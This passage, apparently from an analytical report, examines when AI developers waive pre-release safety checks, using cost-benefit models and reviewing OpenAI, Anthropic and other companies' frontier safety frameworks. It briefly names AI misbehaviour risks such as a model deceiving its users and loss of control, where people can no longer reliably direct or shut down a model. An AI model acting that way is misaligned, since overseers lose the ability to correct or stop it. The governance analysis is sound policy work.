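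*The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), the published version of Nordhaus's reply, concludes that there is no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) also tests the dispute, by putting fat-tailed estimates of warming and damage into a climate-economy model. The results depended strongly on the tails, but under some plausible assumptions the weight given to the future still mattered, which looks more like weak dominance than strong.

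AI developers can't repeat Nordhaus's test because they have no record comparable to 57 years of national accounts to check their tail risks against. But even weak dominance undermines a confident waiver. In the middle column of the table, the total is finite, but a developer that considered only losses it had seen before would still miss half of it.

### Releases that developers can't undo

A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers when something goes wrong. But if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards, and the developer can't get the copies back.

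A check is worth less when the developer can withdraw the model. Suppose that withdrawing a hosted model in time would prevent 90% of the trillion-dollar harm. With a 1-in-10,000 risk, the check adds only $6 million, and the developer should skip it. If the same model had open weights, the check would add the full $60 million. The 90% figure is invented and may be far too high, because withdrawing a model doesn't take back the advice it has already given, and someone could steal the weights.

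Keeping a decision open has a further benefit. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop wilderness whose value is still unknown. Leaving the land alone has extra value because the owner can still develop it after learning more, but can't undo development. This holds even if the owner isn't risk-averse. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value.

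Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring $150 million more in benefits than hosting it, and that the 1-in-10,000 risk of losing $1 trillion applies only to open weights. Publishing now has an expected gain of $50 million, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But suppose the developer could host the model for three months first, losing $10 million in benefits but revealing any dangerous defect. The developer would almost always find none and publish, for an expected gain of about $140 million. If the three months revealed only 60% of such defects, the expected gain would still be about $100 million, twice that of publishing now. A developer that compared only publishing now with never publishing would overlook the better option of hosting the model first.

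Launching first and testing afterwards is much easier to defend for a hosted model than for one with open weights, because the developer can restrict a hosted model the same day the red team finds a problem. After an open-weight release, the red team's findings may still help with the next model, but they can no longer protect anyone from the one already released.

Irreversibility isn't always a reason to wait, because delay can also cause irreversible harm. If a model would help stop an ongoing epidemic, the developer can't undo the deaths that occur during the delay.

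### Losses beyond what a developer can pay

All these calculations count everyone's losses, but a developer thinking only about its own finances would count far less. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) points out that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 in liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. He also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage, because most of the possible damage would fall on other people.

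In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on precautions, which reduce the probability of an accident to p(x). Society is best off when x plus p(x) times the loss is smallest. A risk-neutral firm whose assets y are smaller than the loss instead minimizes x plus p(x) times y. Under strict liability, which makes a firm pay whenever it causes harm, a firm with few enough assets takes no precautions.

If the AI developer can lose at most $50 billion, a 1-in-10,000 risk and a 60% detection rate make the check worth an extra $3 million to the developer, compared with $60 million to society. Adding the original $2.88 million brings the developer's total to $5.88 million, still far below the $14 million cost of the delay. The developer would have to believe the risk was above about 1 in 2,700 to justify the check on financial grounds, while the break-even point for society is 1 in 54,000. A developer with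 honest estimates, excellent tests and no reckless staff could therefore still skip a check that would save society $60 million on average.

The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a firm liable only if it failed to take proper care. If a court would count the check as proper care, running it removes all $5 million of the developer's expected liability for the disaster, instead of 60% of it. This gives the developer a stronger incentive to run the check, but not enough to justify the delay here.

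Insurance doesn't solve this by itself, because the developer has little reason to buy full cover. If it insured the full $1 trillion, 95% of the premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise leave to the victims. Governments can require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or to insure. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) argues that these rules can improve firms' decisions but may also keep out firms that ought to operate but have few assets. Compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful when the insurer can observe how careful they are, and can make them less careful when it can't. An insurer of AI developers would therefore need to know which checks they had waived.

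Executives may care about a disaster for reasons other than its cost to the company. The calculation shows only that their financial duty to shareholders gives them little reason to care about one.

### Rules that limit the trade-off

Other dangerous industries have faced the same difficulty, and many don't let an operator decide by weighing its own costs and benefits. They often use a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a given harm may be. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, convert this to one such event in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. For UK nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year.

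If a developer accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm, that probability is at the top of the range that UK nuclear regulators will tolerate for a single death. But AI developers can't simply copy another industry's limit, because the limits vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

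A risk threshold helps with release pressure because a developer that has set its limit beforehand can't decide the week before launch that a somewhat higher risk is acceptable. But it can still revise its estimate of the risk, and a firm limit gives it more reason to do so. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this problem and think current risk estimates are too unreliable to determine a release on their own. They recommend that developers use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, since testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how much harm will follow.

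Many industries add a middle zone in which an operator must keep reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In this zone, operators can usually refuse a safety measure only if its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. In the example with a 1-in-100,000 tail risk, the check costs $14 million and is worth $8.88 million, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, a cost about 1.6 times the benefit is probably not grossly disproportionate, so the developer would have to run the check. At a tail risk of one in a million, the cost is four times the benefit, and the developer has a better case for refusing. Critics call the standard vague and say that it can discourage innovation. Someone does have to decide what ratio counts as grossly disproportionate, and a developer under pressure to launch will want a low threshold so that it can refuse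 more checks.

A fixed limit on risk takes the cost of delay out of the decision. Campos and colleagues propose that a developer first state the risk it will tolerate, either as probability times severity or as a limit on the probability of a particular scenario, such as a 10% annual chance that a language model enables an attack on critical infrastructure. The developer then works out how strong its safeguards must be for a model of a given ability. If it can't make them strong enough, it must pause development. According to Campos and colleagues, AI developers currently set this tolerance only implicitly, through the safeguards they choose.

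A limit on the probability of disaster can be very demanding. Suppose a developer may not release a model while the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster is above one in a million, and the chance is currently 1 in 100,000. Passing one check with a 60% detection rate only reduces it to 1 in 250,000, so the developer needs three such independent checks, or better safeguards. The limit is even harder to meet because the argument for safety may be flawed. If a safety case has a 1% chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a 1% chance of disaster, that safety case alone can't bring the risk much below 1 in 10,000.

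Campos and colleagues would reduce the cost of their rule by doing much of the work, including risk modelling and choosing thresholds, before the final training run. This early preparation could matter as much as any of the principles above. If it shortened the delay from 14 days to 5, the check would cost $5 million, and the developer should run it at a probability of 1 in 100,000 even under the ordinary expected-cost rule.

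### The objections to precaution

If small probabilities of huge losses can justify a check, anyone can justify any check by imagining a large enough loss. A 1-in-10-million chance of losing $1 quadrillion has the same expected cost as a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 trillion, and there is even less evidence about the rarer loss. Philosophers call accepting such reasoning "fanaticism". A common illustration is "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger extracts money by threatening an absurdly large harm. Nordhaus found the same problem in the kind of utility function that Weitzman used, which implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of impact were 10^−1,000,000.

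*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, answers this objection by arguing that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair point about AI as a whole, but it applies less to one check on one release. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a disaster from AI, spread evenly over 500 releases. Each release then carries a risk of about 1 in 10,000, and an ordinary test might remove only a small part of that. So the developer still faces small probabilities, though not absurdly small ones.

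A developer could ignore any harm whose probability is below a cut-off, such as one in a million. This would stop Pascal's mugger, but a team could get around it by dividing a release into pieces small enough that the risk from each falls below the cut-off. It seems better for the developer to require a plausible account of how the harm would occur, and of how the check would detect it, before including the loss in the expected-cost calculation. That would exclude invented threats but still count the risk from a model that has just crossed a warning threshold for biological weapons.

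The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more broadly to strong precautionary rules. Most decisions carry risks on both sides, so a rule against taking any serious risk can forbid every option, including doing nothing. Suppose a model finds security flaws, and releasing it two weeks earlier would have a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a trillion-dollar cyberattack. The delay would then add $10 million to the expected cost of the check, raising it from $14 million to $24 million. The developer should still run the check if the model carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of its own, but the margin is smaller. A developer that counts very unlikely harms should also count very unlikely benefits, and apply the same standard of evidence to both.

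The objection works well against a rule that considers only the risks of release, but less well against a limit on one kind of disaster, because the developer can get the benefits in other ways. For example, it could give the security model to vetted defenders first and finish the review before releasing the model to everyone.

Less careful rivals can also lower the estimated value of a check. Suppose a competitor will release an equally dangerous model four weeks later whatever the developer does. The developer could argue that its own release adds only four weeks of risk. If the risk is spread evenly over a year, the check is then worth about $4.6 million instead of $60 million. But Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers count the systems they expect from competitors as part of the existing risk, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

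The argument's strength depends on what the check is looking for. If several models already help people write a certain kind of malicious code, one more may add little harm. But a rival's launch doesn't justify skipping a check for whether the developer's own model will deceive its users, because other models may not have that defect.

### Which checks each view would let a developer waive

The table applies four rules to the same check. The ALARP row assumes a cost is grossly disproportionate when it exceeds three times the benefit, and the last row assumes a limit of one in a million. The delay costs $14 million in the base example and $70 million when the developer is racing a rival for a $2 billion advantage.

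| Rule | 1 in 100,000 risk, $14 million delay | 1 in 10,000 risk, $14 million delay | 1 in 100,000 risk, $70 million delay | 1 in 10,000 risk, $70 million delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, developer's losses only | Waive | Waive | Waive | Waive |
| Expected cost, everyone's losses | Waive | Run | Waive | Waive |
| ALARP | Run | Run | Waive | Run |
| Fixed limit | Run | Run | Run | Run |

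Without any tail risk, the developer could waive the check under all four rules, because the cost is almost five times the benefit and no catastrophic limit applies. This is probably the case for a large share of ordinary checks, such as those for minor changes to a product that has already had a full review.

A developer that considers only its own losses could waive tests for dangerous abilities and safeguard strength in all four cases. One that counts everyone's losses would waive them when it thinks the risk is low or the losses from delay are very large, and a race with a rival can make those losses that large. Only the fixed limit is unaffected by release pressure, because it doesn't include losses from delay. The case for such a limit is stronger for a model with open weights, since the developer can't correct a mistake later.

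Tail risk also weakens probably the best reason for skipping a check, which is that another check has already looked for the same problems. In the base example, a second independent check was worth only $1.16 million after the model had passed the first. With a 1-in-10,000 tail risk, 40% of that risk remains after the first check, and the second is worth another $24 million. A developer that counts everyone's losses should then run both.

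## Company policies: what triggers a review and who can approve release

In the last example, only a fixed limit on risk kept the cost of delay out of the decision. Some safety frameworks contain rules that look like fixed limits. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt development of any model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The rule takes effect only when OpenAI itself decides that a model has reached that level, so how firm the limit is depends on who judges the model, what evidence they need and who can overrule them.

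OpenAI describes its approval process step by step, so it is a good case to follow in detail. The second version of its framework, from April 2025, still seems to be in force. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, but its *Safety* page lists no new version between 7 October and 9 November.

### Which releases OpenAI has to review

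OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A High model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a Critical model creates an unprecedented one. "Severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a High model could help a novice make a known threat, while a Critical model could help an expert develop a dangerous new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is developing a Critical one.

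The review trigger is a "plausible chance" that a release will reach a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't already address. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company;
- any agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances the frontier, including significant agents for internal use only;
- a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights or letting customers train it further;
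- a small update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, whose abilities turn out to have increased unexpectedly.

OpenAI's testing rule clearly covers a new flagship model. It requires testing of a small update only if OpenAI knows that the update's abilities have jumped. Finding that out takes a quicker test first, which the rule doesn't specify. When it is unclear whether a model is covered, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group decides.

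OpenAI's policy also has a written exemption for versions of a model that the company compresses or trains further. If the original model had not crossed the High threshold, these versions will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their abilities have increased significantly. The company also expects to reuse safeguards, so that most releases will need few new ones and little new stress-testing. This is sensible when the old safeguards work equally well on the new model. But an experienced team in a hurry can usually explain why they should work, and may want to skip the stress-testing that would show if they don't.

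### Automated tests and deeper ones

Every covered model goes through what OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests. The company sets a warning mark for each test in advance, such as 31% on the virology questions it gave Astra. "Deep dives" are slower and include red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside testers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests have to keep up.

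OpenAI's rules require the automated tests but leave the deep dives mostly optional. If no score passes its warning mark, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action. If the group needs more evidence, it can ask for a deep dive. OpenAI's policy therefore allows it to skip the checks most likely to delay a launch.

Using automated tests to decide which models get a deep dive is a reasonable way to ration scarce experts. It follows the expected-cost rule, since a deep dive is worth more when a test has already suggested danger. But these tests can miss dangerous models. If 5% of covered releases have crossed a threshold and the tests flag 90% of those, one release in 200 will have crossed it without being flagged. OpenAI could learn how often this happens only by examining some of the models that passed. It mentions periodic deep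 dives to validate the automated tests but sets no schedule for them.

OpenAI doesn't rely on test scores alone. It makes a "holistic judgment" based on everything it knows, including how good the test was. Some judgment is unavoidable, because a broken test can produce a misleadingly high score and a model that refuses every question can produce a misleadingly low one. OpenAI tries to avoid false low scores by testing versions that rarely refuse, with the best tools available. But the discretion to discount flawed scores also makes it possible to discount scores that are merely inconvenient.

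Outside testing depends on OpenAI's judgment. The company decides whether a release warrants it, and then uses outsiders "when available and feasible". On a short schedule, outside testing is less likely to meet either condition. Few specialist laboratories can start work at a few days' notice, and a month-long test isn't feasible if the launch is in two weeks.

### Who approves a release at OpenAI

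OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads two reports. One covers what the model can do, and the other covers the planned safeguards, how well they work and the risk that remains once they are in place. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited launch. OpenAI says the group will try to make its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That may just mean it won't ask for useless tests, but it is also an instruction to consider the launch plan.

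The group only advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes every final decision and can accept any residual risk. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and chooses the chair. Leadership can also make decisions without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster".

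Suppose the group reports on Monday that the safeguards for Friday's launch are too weak. The chief executive can delay, restrict access, or disagree and launch. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so in theory a launch with inadequate safeguards would be a breach. But leadership makes the final decision on what is sufficient, and the framework sets no numerical limit on the risk leadership may accept. An outsider would find it very hard to show that leadership had broken the rule rather than judged the evidence differently.

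OpenAI also states no limits on delegation. It doesn't specify how senior the designated person must be, which releases they may approve, or whether they may also be responsible for the product. It sets no threshold for delegated approval like the 1% line in the earlier example. The chief executive may well decide every important case personally, but the policy doesn't require it.

Giving one person the final decision makes it clear who is responsible and prevents a divided committee from blocking a launch or an urgent withdrawal. OpenAI also has a fast track for its Safety Advisory Group, but it is for risks of severe harm that develop quickly, not for late products. Having a single decision-maker works least well when the danger is uncertain and the launch date is fixed, because the person who must answer for a missed date also decides how much risk is acceptable.

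OpenAI's board is the main check on its chief executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But OpenAI doesn't require leadership to wait for the committee before launching. If the directors learn of a disputed release after launch, they can still restrict a hosted model, but they can't recall published weights.

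The table shows how these rules apply at different points in a review.

| Review trigger | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Exceptions | Disclosure of exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is unclear whether a release is covered | Nobody specified | Safety Advisory Group | Unclear, as leadership can act without the group | Models derived from one below High ordinarily need nothing more | None specified |
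| A covered model has finished its automated tests | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Board | No deep dive if the group sees no need | Scope of testing, for major releases |
| A model has reached High | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Board | Leadership can reject the advice or decide without it | Reasons for release, for major releases |
| A rival has released a dangerous model with weaker safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Board | OpenAI can lower its own requirements | Public acknowledgement |

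For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results, its reasons for releasing the model and any other decisive context. It may redact or summarize this to protect safety or its intellectual property. The framework doesn't explicitly require OpenAI to reveal that leadership rejected the group's advice. OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning internally, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. An overruled recommendation would therefore leave a written record, but outsiders would probably see it only if somebody leaked it.

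### When a rival releases first

A company that keeps strict safeguards while a competitor drops them may lose customers without making the public much safer. OpenAI's framework accounts for this by letting the company lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

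These conditions stop OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than the rival's, but they let it weaken them to nearly the same level. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempted misuse and a competitor launches with safeguards that stop 80%. Under the comparison alone, OpenAI could drop to 81%. If a third company then launches at 50%, OpenAI could drop to 51%. The least careful developer would in effect set the standard for every developer with such a clause.

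The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, and it might, because a weaker filter at OpenAI changes little if anyone can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But "meaningfully" has no numerical threshold, so several relaxations could each look negligible and still add up, as the risks of small releases do. Koessler and colleagues' warning about counting competitors' systems as part of the existing risk applies here.

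A rival can also affect the decision without anyone invoking this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has it consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other companies' safeguards. This happens in every ordinary review, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge publicly each time the baseline makes a difference. If the group thinks "this is already available elsewhere", it could accept weaker safeguards without the public being told that the requirement was lowered.

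### Applying the rule on Critical models

Astra was the first model to test OpenAI's rule on halting development. When OpenAI wrote the rule, it had not decided what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It doesn't seem to have done so in time. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra. OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later.

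According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold. OpenAI says it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. However, some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security rules.

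Whether this satisfied the rule depends on how one reads it. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and in August OpenAI described new ones, such as stronger isolation for risky workloads and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. The company could argue that it had met the condition for those workloads, but it didn't explain in that post how to tell whether the new safeguards were strong enough. A rule is much weaker than it sounds if the developer has yet to write the standard it must meet, because it can write that standard during the halt.

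It is also unclear when the rule began to apply. OpenAI could count from 7 August, when it couldn't rule out Critical abilities, or from 1 September, when it concluded that Astra had them. The earlier date is more cautious, and OpenAI did tighten its monitoring then. In September it went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. It said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

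### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The new policy works alongside the *Preparedness Framework* and refers readers there for more detail on who approves a release.

OpenAI's new policy covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the older framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. The $500 million defect in the base example is below both dollar thresholds. The new policy also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. It sets three tiers of risk for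 each category except manipulation, and the upper two tiers in cybersecurity and biology closely match High and Critical.

OpenAI treats manipulation differently because it thinks monitoring after launch often handles it better than testing beforehand. That could be right, since the effect of an influence campaign depends on how many people run it and whom they target, which a laboratory test can't easily reproduce. This approach also postpones much of the review for this category of risk, so a team that launched without a manipulation test would not be breaking the policy.

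The most useful addition is probably a written justification. Before accepting residual risk, OpenAI documents why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. For example, if the justification relies on a filter catching 95% of dangerous requests and monitoring later shows that it catches only 80%, the company has already stated that its reason for accepting the risk no longer holds. An executive can still accept too much risk, but has to put in writing reasons that may later prove wrong. The policy doesn't promise to publish the justification in full.

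OpenAI also describes lighter tests for use between full assessments, for example when it updates a model or has reason to think the risk has changed. These could give OpenAI a way to notice that a small update had made a model more dangerous, which the older framework's trigger lacked. But the company says only that it "may" run them "from time to time", so a team that skipped one would not be in breach.

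OpenAI will check at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU Code. The exemption for an upcoming release saves staff from revising a report that is about to become less important. However, the old model may stay in use after the new one arrives, and the policy doesn't specify what happens to the postponed update if the new model is late.

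The EU Code lets a developer do less evaluation when a model closely resembles one already judged safe, since repeating the whole assessment would probably reveal little. The Code calls such a model "similarly safe or safer", and OpenAI made a similar argument for Luna, its small, cheap model. Reducing evaluation is justified only if the developer knows the earlier model well and the new one has no new way of causing harm. For example, two models can have the same scores on biology questions but pose different risks because only one can order materials online.

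Small increases can also add up if a developer compares each model only with the one before. Suppose it treats a model as similar if it scores up to 5% higher than its predecessor. After ten such steps, the newest model could score 63% higher than the last fully assessed one. Comparing every new model with the last fully assessed one would prevent this, and would also prevent the same problem when a team splits a launch into parts.

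For European purposes, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks. Material changes to the policy go to them and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update, so the public may learn of a looser rule only after the company has released a model under it.

### How the companies compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, SaferAI, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Each framework got between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with lower scores for phrases like "may consider" than for firm promises.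 One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, and two more then checked the results for consistency.

The scores were low. Anthropic came first with 34% overall and OpenAI second with 33%, while the median was 18%. On governance, which includes who makes decisions and who can challenge them, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35% and the median company 20%. A company that combined the best provision among the twelve companies for each criterion would have scored 75% on governance and 54% overall. This suggests that companies could greatly improve their approval processes by copying one another, without waiting for advances in the science of testing.

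Some of the companies' weakest scores were for having people who could resist a rushed launch. Stelling and colleagues looked for an executive risk officer, a senior person responsible for managing risk, not shipping products. Anthropic scored 75% for documenting a similar role, three companies scored 25% for mentioning something close to it, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. None promised not to interfere with outside testers' reports. The researchers also found it was often unclear who made the final decision or had a veto.

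The table gives their findings on the six other companies whose frameworks matter most here. The Anthropic row describes version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 2025.

| Company | Rule on testing or stopping | Where the company keeps discretion | Governance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Repeats tests at fixed intervals and after set increases in computing; pauses training of more capable models if safeguards fall short | May lower required safeguards if a rival's are weaker | 49% |
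| Microsoft | Repeats tests at least every six months | Doesn't tie its safeguards against misuse to specific capability levels | 25% |
| Amazon | Tests models again with safeguards in place | Doesn't tie its safeguards against misuse to specific capability levels | 21% |
| xAI | "May temporarily" shut down a system | Acts only if the risk is "material and unjustifiable" | 16% |
| Meta | Stops development if safeguards fail | Counts only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat | 15% |
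| Google DeepMind | Has critical capability levels for several risks | Updates safeguards "if deemed necessary" | 12% |

Meta's wording is close to a clause that lets a company lower its safety standard after a rival's release. If a competitor's model already enables the same attack, Meta's model no longer "uniquely" enables it, so the commitment to stop may not apply. Meta would not have to decide separately to lower its standard, as OpenAI would under its clause, because uniqueness is part of Meta's definition of the risk.

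xAI shows how a company can change a limit instead of meeting it. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities, and that the final framework, which came out in August, no longer had them. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. A reader of the final version alone, however, would never know that the model had passed them.

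The study has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They scored what companies wrote, so a careful company with a short policy would score lower than one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. They checked whether a process existed but not how good it was, so a framework could presumably gain points for stating clearly who makes the final decision even if nobody can stop that person. The criteria follow the proposal by Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the study, and SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The choice of criteria also greatly affects the scores. Meta scored 21% overall, slightly above Google DeepMind's 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

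A one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI therefore means nothing, especially since scores on a single criterion often move in steps of 25. The finding that nearly all the frameworks are vague is more reliable, because anyone can check the passages and reasoning the researchers published for all 780 scores.

Vagueness also makes the policies hard to enforce. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The maximum fine would equal the cost of only one day's delay in the base example.

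### Anthropic's old triggers and its new policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had the most precise schedule for testing. Stelling and colleagues gave it 100% on how often a company tests, since it was the only framework to require tests both at a fixed interval and after an increase in computing power. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Testing after an increase in computing power helps detect dangers from a large new training run, and testing at a fixed interval helps detect those from better tools and techniques that need little extra computing. Naver, a South Korean company, had a similar rule, with tests every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance.

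Numerical triggers, such as three months passing, leave managers less room for interpretation than a "plausible chance" of danger. A model could still become dangerous without using much more computing, and a team could stop just below the threshold. But anyone with access to the training records could check whether the company had followed its rule.

Anthropic's old policy was less strict about what came after the tests. If Anthropic couldn't meet its required safeguards, it committed to pausing the training of more capable models. For a model already in use, it promised more loosely to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The policy also had a rival-release clause, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, which said Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had built the same dangerous ability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned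 that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, completely rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. It dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor covered the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), and Transformer, a publication about AI, covered it in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

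The best argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may achieve little, as Gan's model of three competing labs suggests. If the most careful company is the one that stops, frontier development could even become more dangerous. A promise that a company would break under pressure is also worth less than it appears, and withdrawing it in advance may be more honest.

The objection is that the new condition removes the pledge when it would matter most. A developer with a long lead can pause more easily and faces little release pressure, but version 3.0 lets Anthropic continue when a rival is close behind and the pressure is much greater. The rule permits the gamble that a narrow leader takes in the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues. Anthropic also has to judge for itself whether its lead is significant, from what it can learn about competitors' unreleased models, and an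 anxious executive will easily believe that a rival is only weeks away.

The headline about voluntary pauses was overstated, though. OpenAI paused some of its training six months later, when the race was probably at least as close. A company might stop without a written pledge, but then the decision depends on who is in charge and how alarmed they are.

### Where the discretion matters most

At OpenAI, the chief executive's power over the final decision is the broadest, but it may not be the easiest to abuse. By the time the chief executive decides, there are two reports, along with a recommendation and the group's written reasons. The board can ask for all of these documents, so a chief executive who ignores a clear warning takes a personal risk.

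Discretion over what triggers a review is easier to use without anyone noticing. If a product team describes a model as a minor update and nobody disagrees, the Safety Advisory Group may never see it, so there is no recommendation to overrule. The next decision is how to classify the model, which probably matters most for powerful models. Whether Astra was High or Critical determined what safeguards OpenAI needed during development, and the evidence was uncertain enough for honest experts to disagree. OpenAI says it has, out of caution, treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, which reduces this problem. This approach puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch, and it is perhaps the best protection against release pressure in either of the company's policies. It would be stronger if OpenAI promised to do the same for future models.

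Neither of OpenAI's frameworks sets a minimum time for testing, so a review can satisfy every written rule and still be too short to find much, as when Apollo had three days with Astra. Leadership controls both the launch date and the final decision, so it can limit how much evidence the Safety Advisory Group has without rejecting its advice. A rule that outside testers get at least two weeks with the final model would be easy to write and check, but it would constrain the developer at every major launch, which may be why such rules are rare.

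Companies could remove some of this discretion by deciding in advance how much risk they will accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order in established standards. An organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then analyses the risk, and then compares it with those criteria. AI developers have mostly not completed the first step. In the SaferAI study, every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate.

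Whether release pressure enters a risk assessment also depends on which standard the company uses. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the general standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is about safety, covers only the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the general definition, a manager can count a missed launch date as a risk and weigh it against the danger from the model, whereas the safety definition excludes it. A company can therefore claim to follow good risk management even when release pressure is part of the assessment.

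## What developers published at release, against their promises and the law

Outsiders can't watch a developer decide to waive a safety check, but they can compare what it published with the promises or laws in force when the model launched. They can look at when the model and its safety report were released, which tests the report covers, and which version of the model was tested.

The main limit of this method is that a missing report doesn't prove that the developer skipped a test. A company may finish its tests, launch the next day and take a month to write them up. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of developers cut their testing short, that 60% of those publish late, and that 20% of the rest also publish late. A late report then raises the chance of shortened testing from 10% to 25%, which is a good reason to ask questions but not enough to prove a waiver. A report published on time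 can also mislead, because it may describe shortened tests or tests on an earlier model.

| Model | Launch | Safety report | Promise or rule at the time | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | Reports on major releases | It had run tests, and a report was "forthcoming" |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No system card | Findings published with each frontier model | Not a frontier model |
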